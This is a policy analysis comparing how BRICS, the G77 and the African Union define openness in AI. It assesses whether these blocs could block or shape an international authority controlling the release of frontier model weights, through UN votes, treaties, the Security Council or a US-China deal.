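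China's position has no real precedent in these cases. The G77 had no dominant mining power in the seabed talks, and China had its own vaccines but did not sponsor the patent waiver. In AI, China is the leading supplier of open models, which makes it a powerful ally for the rest of the coalition as long as it wants to keep publishing them. If it accepted controls on them in return for a seat on the governing council or better access to chips, the other members would lose their main source of new models. They could not rely on G77 solidarity to prevent this, since China, India and Brazil all voted in 1994 to remove the duty to transfer technology that the G77 had spent years negotiating.

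## How far the blocs agree on openness

Governments in all three blocs praise openness, but they mean different things by it. BRICS leaders used the word for source code and models, the G77 for "ecosystems", and the African Union mainly for data. A proposal to restrict the publication of model weights would therefore conflict with some of these positions but not others.

### The texts side by side

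The table compares the AI statement that BRICS leaders adopted in July 2025, the statement the G77's chair delivered in Geneva in July 2026, and the continental strategy that AU foreign ministers adopted in July 2024. Its labels describe only how strong the wording is. "Commitment" means governments wrote that they must, shall or will do something, or set themselves a dated goal. "Encouragement" means they supported something without requiring it, and "qualified mention" means they attached a condition or raised the subject only in passing.

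| Subject | BRICS, 2025 | G77, 2026 | African Union, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Qualified mention: encouraged "in line with national policies and priorities" | Silence | Qualified mention: "basic open source or robotics", as a school subject |
| Open models or weights | Encouragement: "open foundational models" | Silence | Silence |
| Technology transfer | Qualified mention: a balance to safeguard "the international transfer of technology" | Commitment: it "must also remain" part of cooperation | Silence |
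| Chips and computing | Encouragement: access to "critical components" | Commitment: closing gaps in "computing capacity" | Commitment: "ensure the availability of AI infrastructure" by 2030 |
| Intellectual property | Commitment: protection "must be in place" | Silence | Encouragement: "respecting intellectual property rights" |
| The UN's role | Commitment: governance "through the United Nations system" | Encouragement: "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" | Qualified mention: UNESCO's ethics principles as a "global regulatory framework" |
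| National control | Commitment: "must operate under national regulatory frameworks" | Commitment: "full respect for national sovereignty" | Commitment: help states "self-manage their data and AI" |
| Unilateral restrictions | Qualified mention: "avoid barriers to global AI development", without naming sanctions | Silence | Silence in the chapter on governance |
| Safety risks | Qualified mention: "immediate and long-term risks", under national policies | Qualified mention: principles that "must be accompanied by concrete support" | Commitment: a board that "reviews applications" to build large systems |

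National control is the only subject on which all three blocs made a commitment. They came next closest to agreement on computing, where BRICS leaders offered encouragement but no commitment. Only BRICS supported open models, and it did so in a three-word phrase. The African Union did not mention open models but went furthest on safety.

A few of these labels would change if the table included other texts. BRICS ministers condemned "unilateral coercive measures" in the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*. The New Delhi leaders raised serious concerns about unilateral tariffs and other trade barriers, according to Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026). The G77 warned about restrictions on "technology flows" two months before Geneva, and the AU's Peace and Security Council supported technology transfer in April 2026. But the BRICS ministers,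 the G77 and the AU council did not ask for open weights.

The African Union (AU) says almost nothing about open source, which is a little surprising because its strategy treats the use of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a sign of progress. The AU noted that Africa's share of GitHub users had grown from 0.5% in 2010 to around 2.7% in 2020, but its policy proposals focus on data instead. The draft plan for carrying out the strategy also aims to "encourage accessibility of public and private data for AI models", according to Press Council of South Africa's *Data access essential for implementing AU’s Continental AI Strategy*. Access to private data would demand a lot of companies, but it would help Africans train their own models without obliging anyone to publish one.

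### Three meanings of openness

A diplomat who calls for open AI may mean that anyone should be able to download the models, that every country should have access on fair terms, or that every country should decide for itself. A country can have one of these without the others. El Salvador's pupils got an AI tutor from xAI without anyone having to download a model. A university whose computers cannot run a large model gains little from permission to download it. A government that bars its ministries from using foreign models is deciding for itself, even though the ban reduces their access.

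The blocs have no common position on downloading. Only BRICS has wording that supports it, and China is its most active supporter. At the New Delhi summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI "zone" (Euronews, *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'*, 2026), which other outlets called a "community". Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* that China would lead it, support cooperation on large language models, and offer seminars and training courses.

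Stan concluded that the other leaders were not persuaded by Xi's proposed community, because their joint declaration did not mention it. The omission is weak evidence, since the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday and Xi presented the community on Sunday. Chinese negotiators may have tried to get it into the text beforehand and failed, or they may have kept it for the speech. India, the host, had not yet responded when Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) covered the offer. The declaration's wording on AI, which calls for access "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", repeats what the foreign ministers had agreed in May.

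Xi's proposal also had less to do with downloading models than its name suggests. Anyone in a BRICS country can already download DeepSeek or Qwen, and courses and joint projects would mostly help people use them. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. This free access may be why the G77 and the AU have not asked for downloadable models, since governments seldom negotiate for something they already get free. They might become much more vocal if they lost that access.

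The blocs agree most clearly on fair access. BRICS leaders described it as a right, and in Geneva the G77 asked for "fair access to data and digital infrastructure". They agree less about who should provide it. BRICS leaders expected "domestic measures" to close the gaps in infrastructure, the G77 wants voluntary financing, and the AU hopes for African investment and foreign partners. None of them has put a duty on a particular supplier, so their agreement has not been tested by requiring anyone to pay.

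All three also object to outsiders deciding for them, but they have different outsiders in mind. The G77 said in Geneva that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by those" with the greatest technological capabilities. Seats on a governing council could resolve that complaint about exclusion. BRICS leaders wanted global governance to operate "under" national rules, which on a strict reading would rule out any outside decision, even one in which they had a vote.

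The AU was as worried about foreign technology as about foreign rules. It listed "external influence from AI technologies developed outside Africa" as a risk to sovereignty, which describes a Chinese or American model even if an African ministry runs it on its own machines. But the AU would let a continental board review large systems, so it does not seem to see African institutions as outsiders.

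Fair access and national control can also conflict. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Xinhua reported, presumably with American export controls in mind. But if every government decides for itself, Washington can cut off foreign users of an American model and Beijing can withhold the weights of China's best models from other countries. Three months after the speech, China's ministries proposed their own export restrictions.

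A country that imports AI models can count on them only if the suppliers' governments give up some of their freedom to refuse access. G77 leaders came close to demanding this in Havana in 2023, when they said that nobody should restrict developing countries' access to information technology. BRICS leaders have not gone that far. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that their foreign ministers called for equitable access to AI resources and respect for sovereignty in the same sentence in September 2025. That sentence leaves open which takes priority when a supplier refuses access.

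### A delay with guaranteed access

A hypothetical rule shows how these meanings differ. An international body could delay the publication of only the most capable weights, for six months, while every country had guaranteed, affordable access to the model on a server. Developers could publish all other models freely. The rule would restrict downloading, protect access and let an outside body decide whether to delay publication.

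The European Union supports openness in general but already treats the most capable open models differently, though it does not delay their release. Its AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork if they make the weights and architecture public and let others use and modify the model for free. Stan explains that this exemption does not apply to models that carry "systemic risk". Unlike BRICS, the EU has defined "open".

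The blocs' texts contain arguments for both sides:

| Text | Clauses that would support the rule | Clauses that would oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS, 2025 | The right to "benefit from" and "use" AI; "collectively addressing" malicious uses; "a prudent approach" to AGI | The right to "develop" AI; "technological autonomy"; letting researchers "scrutinize, audit, and contribute" |
| G77, 2026 | "Safe, secure, trustworthy" AI; concrete help for poorer countries | Capacity to "adapt it to national contexts"; respect for "policy space" |
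| African Union, 2024 | Review of "novel, large-scale AI systems"; "risk-based regulations" | Foreign influence on "national sovereignty"; African control of data |

The supporting clauses are mostly about using AI and keeping it safe, both of which a server allows, while the opposing clauses are mostly about building and changing AI. Engineers in Lagos could not retrain a model on Yoruba or Hausa if they could only send questions to a server, and a hospital that used the server would have to send patients' data abroad.

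Better terms could meet many of these objections. The body could let developers in every country fine-tune the model on the server, give independent researchers supervised access to the weights, and place servers on several continents so that sensitive data stayed in the region. Setting a fixed end date for the delay would also help, since a delay that officials could keep renewing would amount to a ban.

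A guarantee of access would have to bind governments as well as companies, because one that the host country could suspend on security grounds would do little for the countries that most needed it. No contract with Anthropic would have prevented the withdrawal of its two models in June 2026.

Six months is also a long time at the current pace of development. If the whole delay were added to the estimated four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities, open models would trail closed ones by ten to thirteen months. Users of the server would hardly notice, but a government that needed its own copy, perhaps because it was under sanctions, would fall much further behind.

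On the strict reading of "under", BRICS leaders would have to reject the rule whatever its terms, even if the delay were short. But the introduction to their statement says that governments should apply their guidelines "through either domestic or applicable international frameworks", in "consensus-based processes". A government that liked the rule could cite this sentence to argue that a body created by consensus was acceptable. On wording alone, the rule would be easiest to reconcile with the G77's statement, because the group asked for access and a part in the decisions and never mentioned downloading.

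### Support for limits within developing countries

The blocs' own texts give reason to doubt that developing countries want companies to publish everything, though some observers have assumed so because the blocs favor access. The African Union proposed a review board, asked its members for new rules to address the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems", and told its Commission to hold an annual conference on the subject. The strategy also recalls a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked governments to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle.

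In May 2026, BRICS foreign ministers supported UN discussions on a "universal legal framework" for security in the use of information technology, according to the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*. This shows that they did not reject outside rules on principle, although they were thinking of how states behave online, not of AI models.

Brazil's legislation also suggests that its lawmakers do not regard every restriction on AI as an attack on development. The bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It mainly concerns what AI systems do to people, so it is only indirect evidence of lawmakers' views on model weights.

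China is the most striking case because it promotes open models abroad. In the Shanghai speech where he encouraged open source, Xi also insisted that AI must always remain under human control, Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*. After the New Delhi summit, official Chinese commentary indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*. Beijing's draft export rules and DeepSeek's new release policy both came later, so the commentary seems to have reflected a real change in thinking.

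Most of these limits, however, concern uses of AI such as surveillance, discrimination, fraud and weapons. Outside China, few officials in these countries have said anything about restricting the publication of models. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that developing countries oppose all limits, but it does not show that they would support limits on publishing model weights.

Campaigners in developing countries have been blunter than their governments. In July 2026, just before the Geneva Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement. The forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations, and the alliance has 26 members across Africa, Asia and Latin America. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes their complaint that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations"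 dominate AI and control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

Southern civil society groups do not treat Chinese companies as allies just because they give models away. The G77 could hardly say this, since it speaks together with China. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the groups argue even open-source models are "often dependent on closed/proprietary infrastructure systems" for hosting and distribution. This is a strong point about large models, which most users have to run on rented machines, but it applies much less to small ones that fit on a laptop.

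Lean also cites a figure from the American think tank RAND that complicates the claim that American and Chinese models dominate together. In August 2025, American language models received about 93% of visits to the main model websites, and Chinese ones about 6%. But website traffic is a poor measure of the influence of open models, because copies that people run on their own machines generate no visits. The figure is also old for a market that has changed so quickly.

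The two coalitions want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which means taking care to prevent serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur. For model weights, this would favour testing before release. The campaigners also called for a worldwide moratorium on "the sale and use" of systems that endanger human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. That wording would probably not cover a general-purpose model that a company publishes free of charge until somebody used it for one of those purposes.

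They combined these limits with a demand for access through a "CERN for AI". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that many European states fund and share. Its AI counterpart would be a public computing facility, with a central hub and a network of research centres open to researchers from developing countries. It could host the delayed model in the hypothetical rule above, so that access would depend less on the goodwill of the developer or its government.

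## Whether the blocs could block or reshape a release authority

Whether BRICS, the G77 and the African Union (AU) could block a release authority depends on how other governments set it up. Those governments could use a UN General Assembly resolution, a treaty negotiated by consensus, a Security Council decision, or an agreement among the few countries whose companies produce frontier models. No negotiations to set one up are under way.

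| Route | Whom it would bind | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Nobody, apart from the UN's own staff and budget | 65 members, if all 193 vote and the text needs two-thirds |
| Treaty by consensus | States that ratify it | Any participant during the talks; afterwards, any state the treaty cannot work without |
| Security Council decision | All UN members | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven of the fifteen members together |
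| Agreement among producers | The states that sign it | The United States or China |

For now, the United States is the main obstacle to all four. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The blocs' power to block would matter only if the United States changed its position, as it might after a serious attack that used a downloaded model.

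### Counting votes in the General Assembly

Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. Under the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, "important questions" need two-thirds of the votes cast, and other questions need a simple majority. Abstentions don't count as votes, so a text passes the two-thirds test if it gets at least twice as many yes votes as no votes.

The G77 and China have 133 votes in the UN General Assembly, or 132 without China. *List of Negotiating Groups*, from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), names 135 participants in the group, but the State of Palestine and the Cook Islands have no vote in the Assembly. The Cook Islands is not a UN member and takes part only in the group's climate meetings, so the G77's own count of 134 members leaves it out. The 133 votes include those of the AU's 54 voting members, all of which belong to the G77.

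The table shows how many members the group could lose on a question that needs a two-thirds majority, if the defectors and every country outside the group vote against the rest of the group.

| | All 193 members vote | 119 votes count, as in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes needed to pass | 129 | 80 |
| No votes needed to block | 65 | 40 |
| Votes of the G77 and China | 133 | At most 77 |
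| Defectors it could afford and still pass a text | 4 | None; it would be at least 3 short |
| Defectors it could afford and still block a text | 68 | At most 37 |
| The AU alone | 54 votes, 11 short of blocking | Could block if 40 of its members voted |

The low-turnout figures come from the United Nations record of the vote on the scientific panel. If the European Union and its partners all took part, they and the United States cast 42 of the 119 votes that counted. That leaves at most 77 for the G77, too few to win a two-thirds vote against everyone else even if the group were united. Low turnout hurts the group's power to pass texts much more than its power to block them, because most of the absent countries are G77 members.

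Abstentions weaken the group less than defections. If every other state voted, the group could still pass a text with 13 of its members abstaining. It could still block one with 102 abstaining, because the remaining 31 votes would be enough.

Some members may also be unable to vote because of unpaid UN contributions. Nine states owed enough to lose their votes in February 2025, according to Report.az's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*, and all nine are in the G77. Without them, the group would have had 124 votes, one more than the 123 it needed. In its eightieth session, the Assembly let Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe vote despite their debts, but a request for Afghanistan failed, the United Nations reported.

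The votes of BRICS members alone could not make up the AU's shortfall. The eight members outside Africa would bring the total to 62, three short of the 65 needed at full attendance. The eight BRICS partner countries outside Africa, which include Kazakhstan and Thailand, would raise it to 70, but only if they all voted with a forum they have not fully joined.

Governments might also argue about which majority applies. Recommendations on international peace and security count as important questions, which need a two-thirds majority, and so do budgetary questions. A body meant to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons would probably count as a peace and security matter, and paying its staff from UN funds would be a budgetary one. The Assembly can add further categories by a simple majority, which is 97 votes if everyone takes part. A reasonably united G77 could therefore impose the two-thirds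 requirement on a text it disliked, so that 65 votes against would defeat it instead of 97.

These sums overstate the group's strength, since it rarely votes as one on contested texts. At most 76 of its members supported Russia's draft on AI governance in November 2026. That many votes would still be enough to block a release authority, even if every other Assembly member voted for it. Blocking is therefore realistic in the Assembly, but passing a text against united opposition would take more discipline than the group has shown on contested AI texts.

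Winning such a vote would not give the group control over model releases. Chapter IV of the UN Charter lets the Assembly approve the UN's budget and divide the cost among members, but on most other matters the Assembly can only make recommendations. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* suggests that the founders accepted equal votes partly because the great powers wanted a UN that would not challenge their national prerogatives. A majority could create an office, elect its director and invite companies to submit their models, but it could not order OpenAI or DeepSeek to withhold a model. If the group instead defeated the resolution, the authority would lack the UN's name and money, but its supporters could still found it outside the UN.

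### Treaties and the Security Council

When governments negotiate a treaty by consensus, one determined delegation can hold up the text, so having 133 votes matters less. Opponents often accept a diluted text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that Russia, Iran and other countries strongly opposed the mainly Western approach to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics because they wanted to protect national sovereignty. All of UNESCO's members adopted it anyway. On the day governments approved the Global Digital Compact, they were still negotiating amendments to it and to the larger pact it belonged to. Neither the recommendation nor the compact is binding, so governments with doubts risked little by joining. They would probably hold out longer over a treaty that could stop a company from publishing its product.

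A treaty can be adopted even when a state blocks consensus on it. In 1996 India refused to let the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, approve the treaty banning nuclear tests. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty has still not entered into force, partly because India is one of 44 named states that must all ratify it first, and India has refused to sign.

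The effect of refusing to ratify would therefore depend on the treaty's rule for entry into force. If a release treaty required sixty ratifications, as the Law of the Sea convention did, the sixty UN members outside the G77 could bring it into force on their own. If it instead required ratification by a list of countries with frontier developers, China could block it by refusing, but a country without such a developer, such as Kenya, could not. A large developing country that does not yet produce frontier models, such as India, would have good reason to ask to be on the list.

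A Security Council decision could bind every UN member, including those that had never agreed to it. It needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. China and Russia, both BRICS members, could each veto it. Other developing countries would have to act together. The three African members could not block the decision by themselves, but African, Asian and Latin American states normally hold seven of the ten elected seats, and if all seven withheld their votes, only eight would remain. They would need every one of the seven, however, and countries outside the G77, such as Japan and Mexico, sometimes hold these seats.

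The Council has made general rules before, as in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from armed groups. Supporters of release controls could cite that as a precedent. BRICS governments that insist on the Council's approval for sanctions would find it awkward to call a Council decision on release controls illegitimate. They could still object that the Council's power to respond to threats to peace does not cover the publication of software.

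### Hosting, relocation and China's supply

A country that stayed outside an agreement could weaken it by letting anyone host the weights of banned models on servers in its territory. People elsewhere could download them unless their own governments blocked the site. A leaked model would then be very hard to contain. But the country could only host weights that somebody had already published or stolen, so it could not offer a model that the developer had submitted for approval and kept private.

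A developer that expected a refusal might move to a country outside the agreement, provided that country had enough chips. The Gulf states would be the obvious candidates, but they depend on American equipment, which gives the United States a way to stop them. China is also watching for such moves. In July 2026 The Straits Times reported that China had investigated AI start-ups that moved abroad for possible breaches of export control laws. It had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China. A small state hoping to become a haven for open models would need both the United States and China to tolerate it.

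China's own power is much greater. As the main supplier of open models, it could defeat a ban by staying out, however many other countries ratified it. If China joined, the blocs would lose their best chance of defeating the ban. Webster notes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Officials evidently did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, three leading Chinese models, as an unacceptable risk.

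Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Chinese officials' minds, since they already watch the Chinese internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason. Two sources in the July report also told Reuters that officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. That worry could lead Beijing to keep its best models secret, or make mutual limits more attractive. Either way, African and Latin American users would have little influence on the decision.

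If China accepted a ban, developers in Lagos or São Paulo could keep using and adapting today's open models. But they would not get the next generation of open models, and the gap between what they could run themselves and what American and Chinese companies sold would widen every few months.

### If Washington and Beijing agree without the others

The United States and China already discuss AI without the rest of BRICS, through the dialogue and incident channel they set up in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Jointly deciding which models companies may publish would go much further, but it would require agreed tests first.

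Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He also said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, likewise sees the talks more as part of a rivalry in which both governments are tightening their hold on frontier AI than as a sign of easing tensions. Rivals can still agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

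Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2027 that no company in either country could publish the weights of models above a certain capability unless both governments approved. The council that Scher and colleagues designed for training runs would work in much the same way. Its members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. Poorer countries outside the council would owe nothing, so they could not threaten to withhold money.

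The other governments could protest in the General Assembly. Without China, the G77 would have 132 votes, three more than a two-thirds majority requires at full attendance. But any resolution would only be a recommendation, and a group that speaks as "the G77 and China" might struggle to condemn China. In the Security Council, both parties to the deal would have a veto.

They could also try to replace the missing models. France has Mistral, a developer of open-weight models, and India and the United Arab Emirates have smaller programmes. But the United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so everyone else would have to compete using the remaining tenth. The two countries would still need other governments' cooperation once another developer began to catch up. They would probably first approach governments with developers close to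 the limit, rather than those with the most votes.

A ban would strengthen the remaining governments in one respect. If the strongest models were available only on servers, developers would have to sell access in each country, and governments could set conditions. Brazil or Indonesia might require local servers or cheap access for universities before letting a company operate. Refusing a company would deprive the government's own citizens of the service, but the threat of losing a large market would influence companies more than a resolution would.

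China would also have a reason to offer its partners something, because a sudden ban would embarrass it in front of the governments that joined its AI cooperation organisation, WAICO. China might ask Washington to let WAICO's members use restricted models on supervised servers. This arrangement would also keep them as customers of Chinese cloud companies. The United States would probably object to Russia's inclusion.

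The deal would still depend on whether the United States and China could agree on what China would get for giving up open release. American chips are the obvious request, but Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. If that continues, Washington will have less to offer, and China will have more reason to keep its freedom to publish.

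### What members could ask for

Most of the blocs' members could not stop a producers' agreement, so they would do better to decide what they want in return for joining one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes national rules that could include "release gate" checks, an international agency to harmonise and monitor them, and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A key incentive in this proposal is that countries that accepted the rules could get advanced chips they might otherwise be denied. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the UN's climate convention, which includes all countries in the talks but asks more of rich ones than of poor ones. The paper also recommends help with training and resources for developing countries.

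Members would not all want the same things:

| Possible demand | Who could grant it | Who would probably want it most |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | The United States | India and the Gulf states |
| Time on shared computers | The United States, China and other donors | African states |
| Guaranteed access to withheld models on servers | Developers and the governments that host them | States without a frontier developer |
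| Exemption for small or specialised models | The agreement's drafters | African and Indian developers |
| Lighter duties and later deadlines | The agreement's drafters | The least developed countries |
| Council seats, or a veto for users as a group | The United States and China | India, Brazil and Nigeria |
| Money and training to test models at home | Richer members | Most of the AU |
| Relief from technology sanctions | Western governments | Russia and Iran |

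The exemption for small models would be the easiest to win, because the producers would give up almost nothing and the authority would have fewer models to examine. Chips and computing time are expensive, but donors can provide them in stages and stop if a country breaks the rules. Council seats would be the hardest to get, because the two powers would give up control over their own companies, and they could cite the vetoes that industrial countries secured in the seabed talks as precedent.

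The differences also make the blocs easy to divide. An American offer of chips might satisfy the Emirates without giving Ethiopia anything, and no likely package would satisfy Russia. To bargain together, members would have to agree beforehand not to accept separate offers. The G77 has never required such a promise on AI, and BRICS could hardly enforce one on governments that have their own agreements with the United States.

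### How much unity would add

The best argument for the blocs' power is that controls on model weights have to work almost everywhere. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) treats this as perhaps the strongest reason to include more states in AI governance. People with bad intentions can move to another country or hide where they are, and climate change and pandemics need broad cooperation for similar reasons. On this view, if the G77 refused as a group to cooperate, leaked weights would have more than a hundred possible host countries. The producers could not police them all, so they would have to bargain with the group. Unity would also help the poorest members, which have nothing to offer on their own but would share in whatever the group obtained.

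Much of this holds for enforcement after a leak, or once powerful models have become cheap to train. It is weaker for required approval before publication, because that has to cover only the countries where developers can build such models.

There is also a more general doubt about whether countries without frontier developers can shape AI governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) discusses Leicht's critique of the theory that "middle powers", which in this literature are the most advanced economies other than the United States and China, can do so. If Germany or Japan would struggle to influence American and Chinese laboratories, most G77 members would struggle more. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose rests on a similar judgement.

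The sceptics seem right that the blocs could not decide whether the authority begins its work. Two governments could start it without the blocs, and either of the two could prevent it even if the blocs supported it. The blocs' cooperation would become more valuable later, as more countries became able to train or host dangerous models. But by then the founders would have settled the voting rules and the list of exempted models, and either founder could veto amendments proposed by newcomers. Bloc members that want a say would have to state their terms while China still publishes its best models and could refuse to stop until the other members had been heard.
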